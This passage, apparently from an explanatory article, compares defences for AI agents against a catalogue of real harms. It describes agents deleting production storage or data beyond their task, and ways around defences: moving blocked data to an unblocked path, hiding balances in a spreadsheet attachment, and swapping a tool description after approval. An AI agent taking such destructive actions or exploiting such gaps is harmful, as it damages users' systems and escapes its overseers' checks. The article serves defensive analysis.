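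The rows cover different incidents, so they don't give a fair ranking of the defences. They do show that a check can fail if it looks only at the form of an action. In one variant, a defence blocked the agent from reading certain paths on a website, so the researchers put the same data at an unblocked path. GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs. In another, a defence scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not look inside an attached spreadsheet.

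A more exact check can close such a gap. In one recreated attack, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which the software compared at every call.

The perfect score for confirmation is probably too optimistic. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired. Real users often stop reading the prompts, and even one who reads them can approve the wrong command, as Alexey Grigorev did.

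Requiring confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when the simulated user had to confirm actions, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent kept waiting for an answer, or that the user refused a step the task needed. With data tracking, the same model finished 18 of 27 (67%).

The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation (63% to 81%) than without a defence (51% to 66%). This does not show that confirmation helped them, because the defended runs cover fewer and different incidents. A fair estimate of how confirmation affects task completion would compare the same tasks with and without it, and have real people answer the prompts.

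### When the ranking changes a decision

Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires, limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. If PocketOS's agent had not been able to find a token that could delete storage, its mistaken guess would have done no damage, and an attacker who planted instructions for the agent could not have used it to delete storage either. Keeping production credentials in an account the agent cannot use also helps against both, as do backups the agent cannot delete. An undo feature helps in fewer cases, since it can restore a file but can't recall a leaked password or a payment.

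The evidence for least privilege is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues recommend it because wrong target and unchecked authority top their list of causes, but their results on defences don't separate the effect of limited credentials from that of other checks on tools. In the control runs of the rebuilt Replit incident, a separate test database prevented all the harm, which supports least privilege more directly.

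Defences that look for planted text protect against only one of these dangers. If a configuration file points to the wrong database by mistake, it contains no attacker's instruction for a filter to find. Fingerprints for approved tools likewise protect mainly against suppliers who turn malicious or get hacked. A warning that the tests will erase live data, by contrast, addresses a hazard that may involve no attacker. Tracking where data came from can stop a theft and perhaps an accidental leak, but it does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

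The ranking matters when a company must choose between such specialised defences and broader ones. Suppose it can afford either a better injection filter or a project to narrow its agents' permissions. A perfect filter would have prevented at most two of the 72 incidents, the prompt injection cases. Narrower permissions could have prevented or reduced the harm from up to 44, the total for wrong target and unchecked authority. On those figures, the filter is the better choice only if an average injection's relative cost multiplied by its reporting factor exceeds 22. If narrower permissions would have helped in only half of the 44, the threshold falls to 11.

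This calculation applies to spending beyond current protection. Developers were already training models to resist planted instructions when the two injection cases happened, so the low number does not justify ending that training. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments faces more attacks than the average agent in the catalogue, so its owner should use a higher weight.

The order of the ranking hardly matters for a company whose agents still hold broad credentials. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, and Wang and colleagues find almost no cases of it among real harms, but both give nearly the same advice on permissions. OWASP tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do once that happens. The same limits apply when the agent makes a mistake without an attacker involved.

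Researchers who build tests can't take this shortcut, because they need separate cases for attacks and accidents. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks include hazards without an attacker, name the incident behind each case, and pair each case with a version that lacks the hazard. Users of such a benchmark could apply their own weights to each kind of failure instead of accepting those built into a single safety score.
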